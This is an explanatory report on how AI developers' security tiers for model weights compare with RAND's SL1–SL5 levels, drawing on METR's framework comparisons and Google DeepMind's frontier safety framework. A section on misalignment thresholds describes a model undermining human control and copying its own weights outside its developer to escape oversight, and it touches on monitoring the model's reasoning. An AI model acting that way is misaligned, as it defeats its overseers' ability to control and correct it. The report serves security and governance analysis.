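# Comparing AI developers' security tiers with the RAND security levels

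## What do the RAND levels measure, and what is being compared with them?

The five RAND security levels measure how well a system protects AI model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They range from SL1, a system that would probably stop an amateur hacker, to SL5, a system that might stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. The levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation. AI developers such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic publish their own security commitments in differing terms, and outside analysts often use the RAND levels to compare them. A comparison that assigns each step of one scale to a step of another is called a crosswalk.

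### Weights, frameworks and tiers

RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the finished weights pays none of that. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, but in 2024 RAND put the cost of running one at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture (the layout of its network), but may be able to work it out from the weights. The developer's monitoring and account bans run on its own servers, so they don't work on a stolen copy, and no one can recall the copy. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently.

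Weights are also easier to guard than most of an AI company's secrets. An engineer can memorize an architecture, but the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. Moving a single terabyte over a connection capped at one megabyte per second would take more than eleven days, which gives defenders some time to notice. Most people who work with a model also need only its answers, so a company can put the weights behind a narrow interface.

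A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for which protections. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Typically the developer names a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability, and states what protections it will apply once a model reaches it. Where the protections for model weights come in steps, each step is a security tier. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an example from Google DeepMind's framework. The threshold is a certain amount of help toward chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the tier required for a model that reaches it is Google DeepMind's own "security level 2". Google DeepMind chose this tier because defences against some of these weapons are hard to build, so a leak of the weights could do great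 damage. A reader who wants to know whether that tier would stop a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service needs an outside scale to judge it by.

### From attackers to levels

RAND built its scale from the attacker's side. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, among them government security specialists, senior security staff at AI companies and people who study insider threats. They then listed the ways in which someone might get at the weights. The list has 38 attack vectors in nine categories:

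- running unauthorised code, for instance through a flaw that the victim has not yet patched
- compromising credentials, by tricking employees or cracking passwords
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing that system, for instance by finding a forgotten and less secure copy of the weights
- attacks specific to AI, such as distillation, in which the attacker trains an imitation on the model's outputs
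- nontrivial access to data or networks, which includes wiretaps and reading the signals that computers leak as radiation
- physical access, from a planted USB device up to a military takeover
- supply chain attacks through vendors, equipment or borrowed code
- human intelligence: bribery, extortion, job candidates whom a foreign service has trained and placed

RAND listed an attack vector if it found that someone had used it in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. Strength against one category of attack does not make up for weakness in another, so a system's level depends far more on its weakest defence than on its average one. For example, an organisation with flawless software can still lose its weights if one administrator can be bribed.

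RAND also sorted attack operations into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). It defines each security level by the operational capacity with the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints both sets of definitions, and the table condenses them. The figures in the table are rough upper bounds for a single operation.

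| Level | Class of attack the system should stop | Staff | Time | Budget | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools and infrastructure |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has far less of everything except access |
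| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades |

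The RAND levels are unevenly spaced, since the attacker's budget grows tenfold from SL3 to SL4 and a hundredfold from SL4 to SL5. The level numbers show the order of the levels, but they can't meaningfully be added or averaged.

The classes also describe operations, although their titles name kinds of people. RAND warns that the titles are only intuitive examples and that the fuller definitions take precedence. A capable hacker group counts as OC2 when it launches untargeted attacks, but may count as OC3 when it seriously targets one company. States also spend more on some operations than on others. According to RAND, the top cyber nations can run OC4 operations more than a hundred times a year, but OC5 covers only their few highest-priority operations.

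OC3 is unusual among the classes in grouping gangs with disgruntled employees. RAND groups them because a robust defence against either costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap. SL3 therefore requires both sets of measures. SL2 does not cover insiders at all, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

To connect vectors with levels, the experts scored each vector from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on how feasible it was for each class of operation to use against an average technology company with ordinary security. RAND then generally placed the defence against a vector in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for OC1 through OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. A company that worries only about criminals and its own staff doesn't need to defend against those eight, so a good SL3 programme can have no defences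 against them.

### Goals and benchmarks

Each level has a security goal, which specifies the attackers that the system must stop, and a security benchmark, which lists the concrete measures that RAND estimates are the minimum needed to meet that goal. The benchmarks are cumulative, so SL4 includes everything in SL1 to SL3.

Most SL1 and SL2 measures, such as multifactor authentication, prompt software updates, encrypted disks and outside security reviews, would be familiar to any competent IT department. The interesting step for AI developers is from SL3 to SL4. The table lists some of what each level adds.

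| | SL3 | SL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Central, restricted storage on dedicated devices | Isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| Use of the weights | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying harder | Confidential computing, where available, in which the processor shields the weights while they are in use; special hardware for every external interface |
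| Premises | Data centres guarded or locked at all times, with sweeps for planted devices | No personal devices near the weights; protection against eavesdropping and the simplest attacks on leaked radiation |
| People | An insider threat programme; approval by several people for sensitive actions | An advanced insider programme with occasional integrity tests; vetting of investors |
| Testing | An elite outside team attacks the system, with access to its design and code | Continuing research into ways of stealing the weights; testers who have dealt with intelligence agencies |
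| Independent layers of security | Two | Four |

A company can still rely on well-made software at SL3, but RAND thinks that at SL4 it can't trust software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. It has to enforce its key security assumptions in specialised hardware, which may mean changing how it sets up its data centres. Researchers also lose convenience and speed, and security staff need the authority to refuse compromises that other departments want. SL5 is stricter still, requiring eight independent layers of security and a completely isolated network for all weights except those being used to serve users.

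A company could meet the goal of SL3 without meeting its benchmark, by stopping OC3 attackers with measures that differ from those on RAND's list. It could also install every measure on the list badly and meet neither in substance. The benchmark can also become outdated, because RAND scored the attacks as they stood in 2024 and expected some to become easier. Nevo expects in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models themselves will strengthen attackers with few resources. If a million dollars buys a better attack than it used to, the old list of measures no longer meets the goal.

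RAND intends the benchmarks to inform security teams' own decisions and describes them as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, calls the benchmark systems "preliminary" on its page *Securing AI Model Weights*. At least one developer, Google DeepMind, ties its tiers to RAND's goals and explicitly excludes the benchmarks.

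The choice between the halves matters more at the top of the scale, because the experts agreed less there about what works. They largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2. On SL3 they differed over details, and some wanted the whole level slightly stricter or looser. On SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others held that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The experts also disagreed about how many people may have access to the weights, with some insisting on the low tens, and about whether limits on output rates are a superb defence or a useless one that obstructs legitimate work. So a company that has installed the SL2 list has done what most specialists would recommend against opportunistic attackers, whereas installing the SL4 list means following one reasonable compromise between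 their conflicting views.

### Whether anyone can reach SL5

RAND wrote that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that carrying out all the measures "will likely require assistance from the national security community". Most of the difficulty comes from connecting the system to the outside world. RAND did not think off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Several items in the SL5 benchmark did not exist yet. Developing them would be slow, but RAND had left out anything that required novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. The report's summary gives five years as an example of how long the critical measures might take.

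Banks and certificate authorities keep cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, sealed devices that use a key on request but never reveal it. As one example of the work still needed, RAND wants an equivalent device for AI that would hold the weights and output only the model's answers.

In a later essay, Nevo, the report's lead author, gives a clearer account of what government help might involve. Nevo wants the US National Security Agency to share its methods for auditing software with AI companies, and wants federal agencies to develop background screening for the companies' staff. Intelligence and military hackers would attack important AI systems in quarterly exercises, using methods that include undisclosed software flaws and physical intrusion. The largest proposal is a set of SL5 data centres, which the government would own and run in partnership with industry at a cost of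 tens of billions of dollars. When writing the essay, Nevo judged that no facility could both make full use of frontier systems and defend them against the top operations of the top states, and that the country was years away from having one.

RAND's position has since moved somewhat. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes an SL5 facility for running trained models that, according to RAND, engineers could build today with proven technologies. The design uses data diodes, devices that let information pass in one direction only, and mathematical proofs that key components behave as intended. Because it also requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The facility is still a plan, and the report urges stakeholders to begin detailed design and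 prototyping. The report overturns RAND's earlier judgement of "not possible" for a closed facility that runs a finished model, but not for the large developers, which also train models, run experiments and serve the public over the internet. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims to make SL5 an available option for developers by 2028 or 2029.

### What "likely" leaves open

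RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that "can likely thwart" the relevant attackers. For SL5, it uses the weaker phrase "could plausibly be claimed to thwart". The definitions of SL2, SL4 and SL5 cover only "most" operations of their class. RAND does not assign a probability to any of these terms or specify a time period or number of attempts.

Different readings of "likely" imply very different levels of protection over repeated attempts. Suppose one reader takes it to mean that a single operation fails 60 percent of the time and another takes it to mean 95 percent. Both are using the word normally, but over ten independent attempts, the weights survive about 0.6 percent of the time on the first reading and about 60 percent on the second. Real attempts are not independent, since a flaw that defeats the defence once will probably defeat it again, and a defence that holds against nine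 similar attacks will probably hold against the tenth. Even so, more attempts make theft more likely. RAND notes that where many operations of a class are likely, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than its feasibility score for a single operation suggests. An attractive target may well face more than one OC4 operation.

RAND also mostly assumes that a state attacker is foreign and works in secret. A developer whose own government might seize the weights or plant people in the company faces a harder problem than the levels describe.

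### Weights and insights

The 2024 levels cover only the theft of model weights, including attempts to copy or imitate them. They do not cover source code, training data, tampering with a model, or misuse of a model through its public interface, so a company could reach SL4 and still have the training method for its best model stolen.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues addressed that gap in July 2026. They cover algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They keep the five operational capacities and use them to define five parallel levels, ISL1 to ISL5, and they call the older levels WSL1 to WSL5 when they need to distinguish the two sets. With help from a workshop and follow-up interviews with 20 experts, they identified 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Most come from the weights report. The six new ones involve everyday situations,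 such as an employee leaving, a stranger drawing a researcher out in conversation, or someone looking over a person's shoulder on a train.

Stolen weights let a thief use one model immediately, whereas stolen insights can improve every model the thief trains, once the thief has the computers, data and engineers to apply them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that insights are also much harder to secure, because they are in documents, chat messages and people's memories. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have a complete picture. At ISL4 this is combined with travel rules, screening at the exits and compulsory holidays, during which colleagues may notice signs of wrongdoing by the absent person. ISL5 can include living quarters on site.

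The insight levels build on the weight levels, because weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them. But a company can pursue different levels for each, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. After July 2026, "SL4" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies weights or insights.

### What a crosswalk has to match

A developer's tier corresponds to a RAND level only if the two match on the attacker, the asset, the chance that the protection holds, and the evidence behind the claim.

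The phrase "state actors" is too broad to match a tier to a RAND level, because it covers anything from a routine operation to a national priority, which are a full level apart. The match depends on signs of how much effort the state is making, such as whether it is targeting this company in particular. It also depends on whether the tier counts employees as possible attackers, since a tier that stops the best criminal gangs but exempts trusted staff meets only half of SL3.

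A tier that applies only to model weights may still not cover every place where they are. RAND considered five settings: training, research, the company's internal use, public access through the company's servers, and copies that customers run on their own machines. Strict rules for the first four give little protection if the rules for customers' copies are loose.

RAND doesn't put a number on an attack's chance of success, so a developer's claim can't be matched to it exactly, and we can only compare how strongly the two are worded. A developer that says its controls make theft "unlikely" roughly matches the wording of SL1 to SL4, while one that says they make theft "harder" is promising less.

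Comparisons between developers' security tiers and the RAND levels mislead most easily when they confuse what protection a developer has promised, what it has in place, and what an outsider can verify. A published framework shows what the developer has promised. Finding out what is in place requires information from inside the company, and verifying it requires access that the company has to grant. An analyst who reads only the frameworks can place the promises on the RAND scale, but the company's actual security may be higher or lower.

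## What do side-by-side comparisons of safety frameworks find about weight security?

The simplest way to compare safety frameworks is to note which subjects each one covers. These comparisons find that almost every published framework includes something about protecting model weights, but they show much less about how strong that protection has to be.

### How METR compares frameworks

The first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (August 2024) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that all three included a commitment to secure the weights of more dangerous models against "increasingly sophisticated adversaries". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had itself proposed the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023.

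At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more signed up later. By March 2025, twelve companies had published one. In its March 2025 edition, METR checked whether the nine newer frameworks contained the elements it had found in the first three. METR's December 2025 edition covers the same twelve companies and uses the newer text where a company had revised its framework.

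METR defines nine elements and searches each framework for passages that fit. It lists the companies with matching passages and quotes them, usually with a page number. It gives no scores and does not judge whether a passage is adequate. Its definition of weight security covers any measures that a company will use to prevent unauthorised people from accessing the weights.

The table shows how many of the twelve frameworks contained each element in METR's two editions of 2025.

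| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
| Model weight security | 11 | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full capabilities | 7 | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of testing | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 | 12 |

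The only framework without weight security is from Naver, a South Korean internet company. METR found that it includes deployment safeguards, which are measures against misuse of a model that the company itself runs, but these don't help once the weights are stolen. Naver may guard its weights well without describing this in its framework.

Weight security is more common in the frameworks than capability thresholds, which METR found in only nine. By METR's reading, Cohere and NVIDIA write about protecting weights but don't define a dangerous capability that would call for stronger protection.

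The twelve companies are also a selected group, because METR can compare only what companies have published. METR's index of frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six companies that signed the Seoul commitments but had published nothing by December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Two other signatories published something narrower. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung released a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Eleven of the 20 signatories, a little over half, therefore have frameworks that cover weight security.

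Even deciding whether an element is present takes some judgement. Between March and December, METR began crediting Cohere with deployment safeguards, and NVIDIA with accountability measures and conditions for halting development. But METR's index lists only the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as updated, so METR seems to have read the same Cohere and NVIDIA texts more generously the second time. The weight security count stayed at eleven, but a stricter reader could probably count one or two fewer.

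### Which versions METR used

The December edition is the latest. METR had listed no 2026 edition by late November 2026. Its publications that year were mostly about individual companies' models, monitoring systems and risk reports.

The December comparison's passage on Anthropic is out of date and no longer a reliable basis for placing the company's present commitments on the RAND scale. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*, which reproduces METR's policy index as of 20 March 2026, shows that Anthropic moved to version 3.0 on 24 February. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind versions were still current on 20 March. By June, METR's *Published company policies* listed Anthropic's version 3.1.

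Revisions to a framework can also leave the count unchanged. In March 2025, METR was still using the December 2023 beta version of OpenAI's framework, in which OpenAI promised security "appropriately tailored" to models with a high or critical level of risk. By December, METR was using version 2, which requires six groups of security practices for models that reach OpenAI's "High" threshold. METR counted OpenAI as having weight security both times, although OpenAI's commitment had become much more specific.

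### What counts as present

METR counts very different commitments equally under its single category. Google DeepMind has tiers that it aligns with RAND's levels, OpenAI has its list of practices, and NVIDIA has one sentence about restricting access and keeping "rigorous security protocols" in place.

The passages also contain different kinds of statements. METR defines the element as measures that a company *will* take, but xAI's passage concerns standards that xAI says it has already implemented, much of Amazon's describes current practice, and Google DeepMind's lists levels that it recommends. The count of eleven therefore includes both promises and companies' accounts of what they already have in place, and METR did not set out to verify either.

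Six of the eleven passages METR quotes indicate which attackers the protection should stop. They come from Anthropic, Magic, G42, Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind, whose passage does so by referring to RAND. The passages from OpenAI, Meta, Cohere, Amazon and NVIDIA describe measures or general aims without specifying a class of attacker that the measures must defeat. The full frameworks may contain more, because METR shortens its quotations. For example, it gives only the headings of OpenAI's six practices. RAND's security goals start from the attacker, so a reader could begin to place the first six on RAND's scale from METR's quotations alone. Placing the other five would require a different approach, such as comparing their measures with RAND's benchmarks.

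METR describes the threat to weights as ranging from opportunistic attackers to top-priority operations by states, which is close to RAND's own range, but it does not assign any company to a RAND level. It does use the levels in an example framework it published as an illustration, which requires security that meets at least RAND's SL3 goals, and more for models that pose greater risks. The comparison leaves out a lot, since a company can satisfy METR's definition of weight security while promising far less than this example requires.

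### Three other comparisons

The UK government's AI Security Institute published *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) for people who write frameworks. The paper summarises what companies, governments and researchers think an effective framework needs, and groups these practices into risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance. Weight security is not one of the main areas, and the areas don't follow RAND's levels. The paper is meant as a starting point for discussion and doesn't score frameworks.

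In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a related blog post from the institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues say that showing a system is safe takes a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that connects them. This suggests a more demanding test than whether a framework includes a topic. For model weights, the claim might be that a particular model's storage would withstand a particular class of attacker. A framework can satisfy METR's definition without making any claim that precise.

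The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include AI developers, based its *Issue Brief* on what its members could agree on. The brief sets out five components of a safety framework: risk identification, thresholds, assessments, mitigation and governance. It gives security as one example of mitigation, describing measures to ensure that a dangerous model "is not stolen". It does not specify who might steal the model, and it uses no RAND levels. It recommends that companies describe their mitigations only as far as they can without weakening them. This is a fair reason to keep some security details private, but companies can still name the attackers they aim to stop, such as criminal gangs and insiders, without revealing much about how they would stop them.

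The Forum later became more confident about how far the industry agrees. In a report introducing a series on how to implement frameworks, it cites the twelve published frameworks as evidence of "a growing industry consensus on responsible development practices". Its report on mitigations gives a more mixed picture, as the Forum writes there that developers often take distinct approaches, depending on factors that include "threat actor capabilities" and "target levels of residual risk". A RAND goal specifies almost exactly these two things, namely which attackers a system should stop and how likely it is to stop them. The consensus therefore doesn't seem to cover the factors that a comparison of security levels would have to start from.

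The third comparison is a table in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. The table covers the same twelve companies' frameworks and lists each one's risks, risk tiers and the safeguards attached to them. It has no separate column for security, and only seven of the twelve rows mention it. METR found weight security in eleven of the twelve frameworks, even though both comparisons used the same versions of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks.

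The difference comes from what the table was meant to summarise. For Microsoft's two highest risk levels, the table gives only "further review and mitigations required", while METR quotes a passage that names the attackers Microsoft wants to stop. For NVIDIA, the table lists the documentation, review or approval required for each risk score but omits the sentence on weights. Only the Google DeepMind row refers to RAND levels, which are 2, 3 and 4. A reader using this table to judge which companies address weight security would wrongly leave out Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI.

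Bengio and colleagues discuss weight security in a short, separate passage on theft and leaks. They write that some developers have made no public security commitments, while others commit to protecting weights against cybercrime syndicates and insider threats. RAND uses nearly the same words for the attackers that SL3 should stop, but Bengio and colleagues do not assign any company a RAND level.

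### How much the agreement means

METR's method shows the evidence, so anyone who thinks NVIDIA's sentence says too little to count can leave it out, which is harder to do with a score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve developers' frameworks and reports a median one third as high as the score a company could reach by adopting every leading practice its peers already use. That figure covers whole frameworks, not just security, but it shows how much quality can vary among documents that share most of their headings.

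The shared headings also come partly from common sources. All twelve companies signed the same Seoul commitments. METR took its checklist from the three earliest frameworks, and the Forum built its components from the Seoul commitments, its members' frameworks and expert advice. The Forum's brief also cites METR's work, and Ben Bucknall, who co-wrote the UK paper, led a chapter of the 2026 report. So when several comparisons treat security as a standard part of a framework, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the groups had worked separately.

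Legal requirements may soon explain much of the agreement among frameworks. METR's December edition quotes California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they secure unreleased weights. It also quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories commit to "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". Neither passage sets a RAND level. Once the law requires a company to address weight security, a framework that does so is weak evidence of how seriously the company takes the problem.

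METR warns that "each policy is unique" and that some differ substantially. NVIDIA and Cohere, for instance, emphasise risks in particular fields of use instead of focusing only on catastrophes, while xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. METR says that including a policy in its index doesn't endorse the policy's substance, and that it hopes to make comparison and critique easier. Its March edition notes that there is no consensus on how to determine an acceptable level of risk. The remark in METR's summary about "increasingly sophisticated adversaries" describes the three frameworks of 2024 but doesn't fit all twelve. The passage METR quotes from Cohere, for example, lists a single set of core controls.

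Bengio and colleagues call the frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that AI companies currently use, but find that the frameworks "vary substantially in scope, thresholds, and enforceability". They also point out that outsiders have done little to assess whether companies comply. Most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce, and there is no standard external audit.

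The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of how well AI companies fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments. The companies did best on marking AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and worst on securing model weights. This is discouraging because nearly every safety framework covers weight security. However, the earlier commitments were separate from the frameworks, so companies may do better this time.

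## Which developers use RAND's levels or similar ones themselves?

Google DeepMind states its security tiers in RAND's own numbers. Its tiers are the only ones that can be placed on the RAND scale without much interpretation, though they come with qualifications that weaken them. Magic, a start-up that builds AI for writing software, says it bases its security measures on RAND's recommendations but doesn't choose a level. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has its own levels, numbered 1 to 4.

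### Google DeepMind's levels and the reasons for them

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets capability thresholds called critical capability levels. Each one is the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in some foreseeable way. The company tests its models for signs that they are approaching these levels. When a model passes an alert threshold, the company assesses it more closely and prepares a response plan. Most response plans combine deployment safeguards with security for the model's weights, but only the security measures have numbered levels.

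The table shows the levels in version 3.0 and in version 3.1, which replaced it in April 2026 and introduced an intermediate "level 2+".

| Threshold | Level in 3.0 | Level in 3.1 | Google DeepMind's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons: the model helps actors with low to medium resources to cause additional harm at severe scale | 2 | 2+ | Defences against some of these threats are hard to build, so a leak could do great damage. But the actors who would gain most are unlikely to attempt theft at the level of OC3 groups. |
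| Cyber: the model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add harm at severe scale | 2 | 2+ | Well-resourced states might want the model. But automated defence and social adaptation could limit the harm, so higher security is probably not worth its cost to innovation. |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory): the model can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2 | 2+ | The harm would come more slowly, and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. Both count against costly security. |
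| Accelerating machine-learning research: use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 | 3 | A thief could move on to more powerful models, with lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI. But the acceleration would come from whole systems and workflows, so the weights alone matter less. |
| Automating machine-learning research: the model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could quickly reach far more powerful capabilities, perhaps with no effective defence against them. This justifies exceptional security despite the cost. |
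| Misalignment: the model's reasoning might allow it to undermine human control | None | None | Google DeepMind described its approach in version 3.0 as illustrative only. |

Each RAND level describes attackers, but Google DeepMind considers who would try to steal the model only when it chooses a level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. There it argues that the people who would benefit most from the model are not capable thieves. The weak point in this argument is that the thief and the eventual user can be different people. A criminal group with OC3 resources could steal the weights and then sell or publish them, and a small group with no hacking skills would still get the model's help.

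Google DeepMind bases its security recommendations for the cyber and manipulation thresholds mostly on how much harm a stolen model would do and what stronger security would cost. It accepts that states might want a model with strong cyber abilities, but still recommends a level that RAND designed for much weaker attackers. The level therefore reflects the company's judgement of how much protection is worth paying for, not its estimate of who will try to steal the weights.

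### What "generally aligned with" leaves open

Google DeepMind explains in a footnote that "security level N" means controls and detection "generally aligned with" the RAND level of the same number. It says it is adopting RAND's security goals and principles but not its benchmarks, and it expects the concrete measures for each level to change substantially over time.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, noted that Google DeepMind does not specify the measures behind these levels, but the company gives examples in footnotes. Level 2 "may include" authentication, physical security, secure storage for models and detection of suspicious activity. Level 3 may add measures to stop any one person from accessing the weights alone, and level 4 may add isolation of the weights and better protected data centres. These examples give a rough idea of each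 level, but Google DeepMind could omit any of them because it says only that the levels "may" include them.

Google DeepMind's choice of goals over benchmarks changes what an inspector would look for. If it had adopted the level 3 benchmark, an inspector with access could go through RAND's list and ask, for example, whether the weights are in central, restricted storage. Most such questions have a yes-or-no answer, and a clear "no" would contradict a claim to meet the benchmark. An outsider without access could check very few of them.

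If the levels are read as goals, a missing measure doesn't contradict a company's claim to meet one, because the company may stop the same attackers in some other way. At level 3, the claim is that the system would probably defeat an OC3 operation by a criminal syndicate or an insider. The most direct check is to have a team with comparable resources try to steal the weights. The claim looks doubtful if the team succeeds and gains some support if it fails, although another team might find a different way in. This test is much less practical at level 4, where the team would have to match a state's operation.

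The absence of known thefts is not strong evidence either. RAND notes that most advanced persistent threats (skilled intruders, such as state hackers, who stay inside a network) go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed also said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The words "generally aligned" make the claim even looser, because Google DeepMind doesn't specify how far a system may fall short of a RAND goal and still qualify. Even a successful theft by a criminal syndicate would therefore not strictly disprove that the system's security was at level 3. From the public text, an outsider can check which level Google DeepMind recommends for each threshold and whether it later changes the recommendation. Checking whether the company has applied that level to a particular model would require information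 about its internal systems.

### A recommended level is not yet a promised one

Google DeepMind presents each level as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply" to models at that threshold. This is a recommendation to the whole industry, including Google, rather than a promise, so Google could release a model with less security than it recommends and still be following its framework.

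The framework comes closest to a commitment in its rules for accepting risk. A model that has reached a threshold for misuse or machine-learning research meets the security requirement if its weights have the recommended level of protection, or if Google DeepMind "otherwise" judges the protection to be adequate. The company might do so because the model's security matches or exceeds that of other models with similar capabilities, or because it thinks the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

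The comparison with other models could lower the standard. Suppose Google DeepMind has a model that substantially accelerates AI research, for which it recommends level 3, and a rival guards an equally capable model at level 2. Google DeepMind could decide that level 2 is adequate for its own model. If the rival had a similar rule, it could justify staying at level 2 by citing Google DeepMind, and neither would ever have to reach level 3.

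The argument for the exception is reasonable if anyone can already download a model with the same abilities, because strict protection for a second one then achieves little. It is weaker when the other model is also secret. A second, poorly guarded model gives thieves another chance, and Google DeepMind would usually have to guess how well its rival protects the first.

Google DeepMind also writes that its overall security may often exceed the recommended levels, so its actual protection could be better or worse than those levels.

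### Why misalignment has no level

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind sets no security level for its two thresholds for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. A model reaches the first when it is aware enough of its situation, and stealthy enough, that, without added safeguards, Google DeepMind can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. It reaches the second when the company can't rule this out even while monitoring the model's relevant outputs. Google DeepMind suggests automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning for the first threshold and describes the response to the second as future work.

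Google DeepMind sets no numbered security level for its misalignment thresholds. This leaves a gap, because a model that tries to escape oversight might copy its own weights to a computer outside the company. Google DeepMind points out that its security measures for the machine-learning research thresholds also protect against this. But a model could reach a misalignment threshold before a research threshold, and that would not by itself trigger any numbered level.

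No RAND level clearly fits an attacker that is itself a model running on its developer's own computers. RAND ranks attackers by their staff, time, budget and starting access. A model has almost no staff, time or budget in the usual sense, but it may have a lot of starting access, so the closest match is probably an insider. Google DeepMind acknowledges a similar problem with machine-learning research, where it uses the RAND levels because they are the most useful reference available, although RAND did not design them for that case.

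### From version 1.0 to version 3.1

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was a pilot with its own table of security mitigation levels. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the risk domains in version 1.0 as autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Google DeepMind lists four versions of the framework: 1.0 (May 2024), 2.0 (February 2025), 3.0 (September 2025) and 3.1 (April 2026).

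Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added recommended security levels to its thresholds. Google DeepMind (2025) listed these recommendations among the main changes in its announcement and said they help identify where the strongest efforts to prevent theft are needed. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* describes detection and monitoring strategies for deceptive alignment, the forerunner of the misalignment domain.

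With version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened the definitions of its thresholds to identify the threats that need the strictest handling. Such a change can matter as much as a new security level, because if a company makes a threshold harder to reach, fewer models need the protection attached to it, even though the listed security level stays the same.

Version 3.1 was still in force in late 2026. Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026) reported on 23 September that it was still the newest edition. In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed a new model against the "tracked capability levels" introduced in version 3.1. These are lower thresholds, for harm that is significant but not severe.

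The main security change in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is level 2+, which now applies to all three misuse thresholds. It starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Examples include a dedicated insider risk team, background checks for staff with sensitive access, round-the-clock incident response and test attacks that imitate advanced persistent threats.

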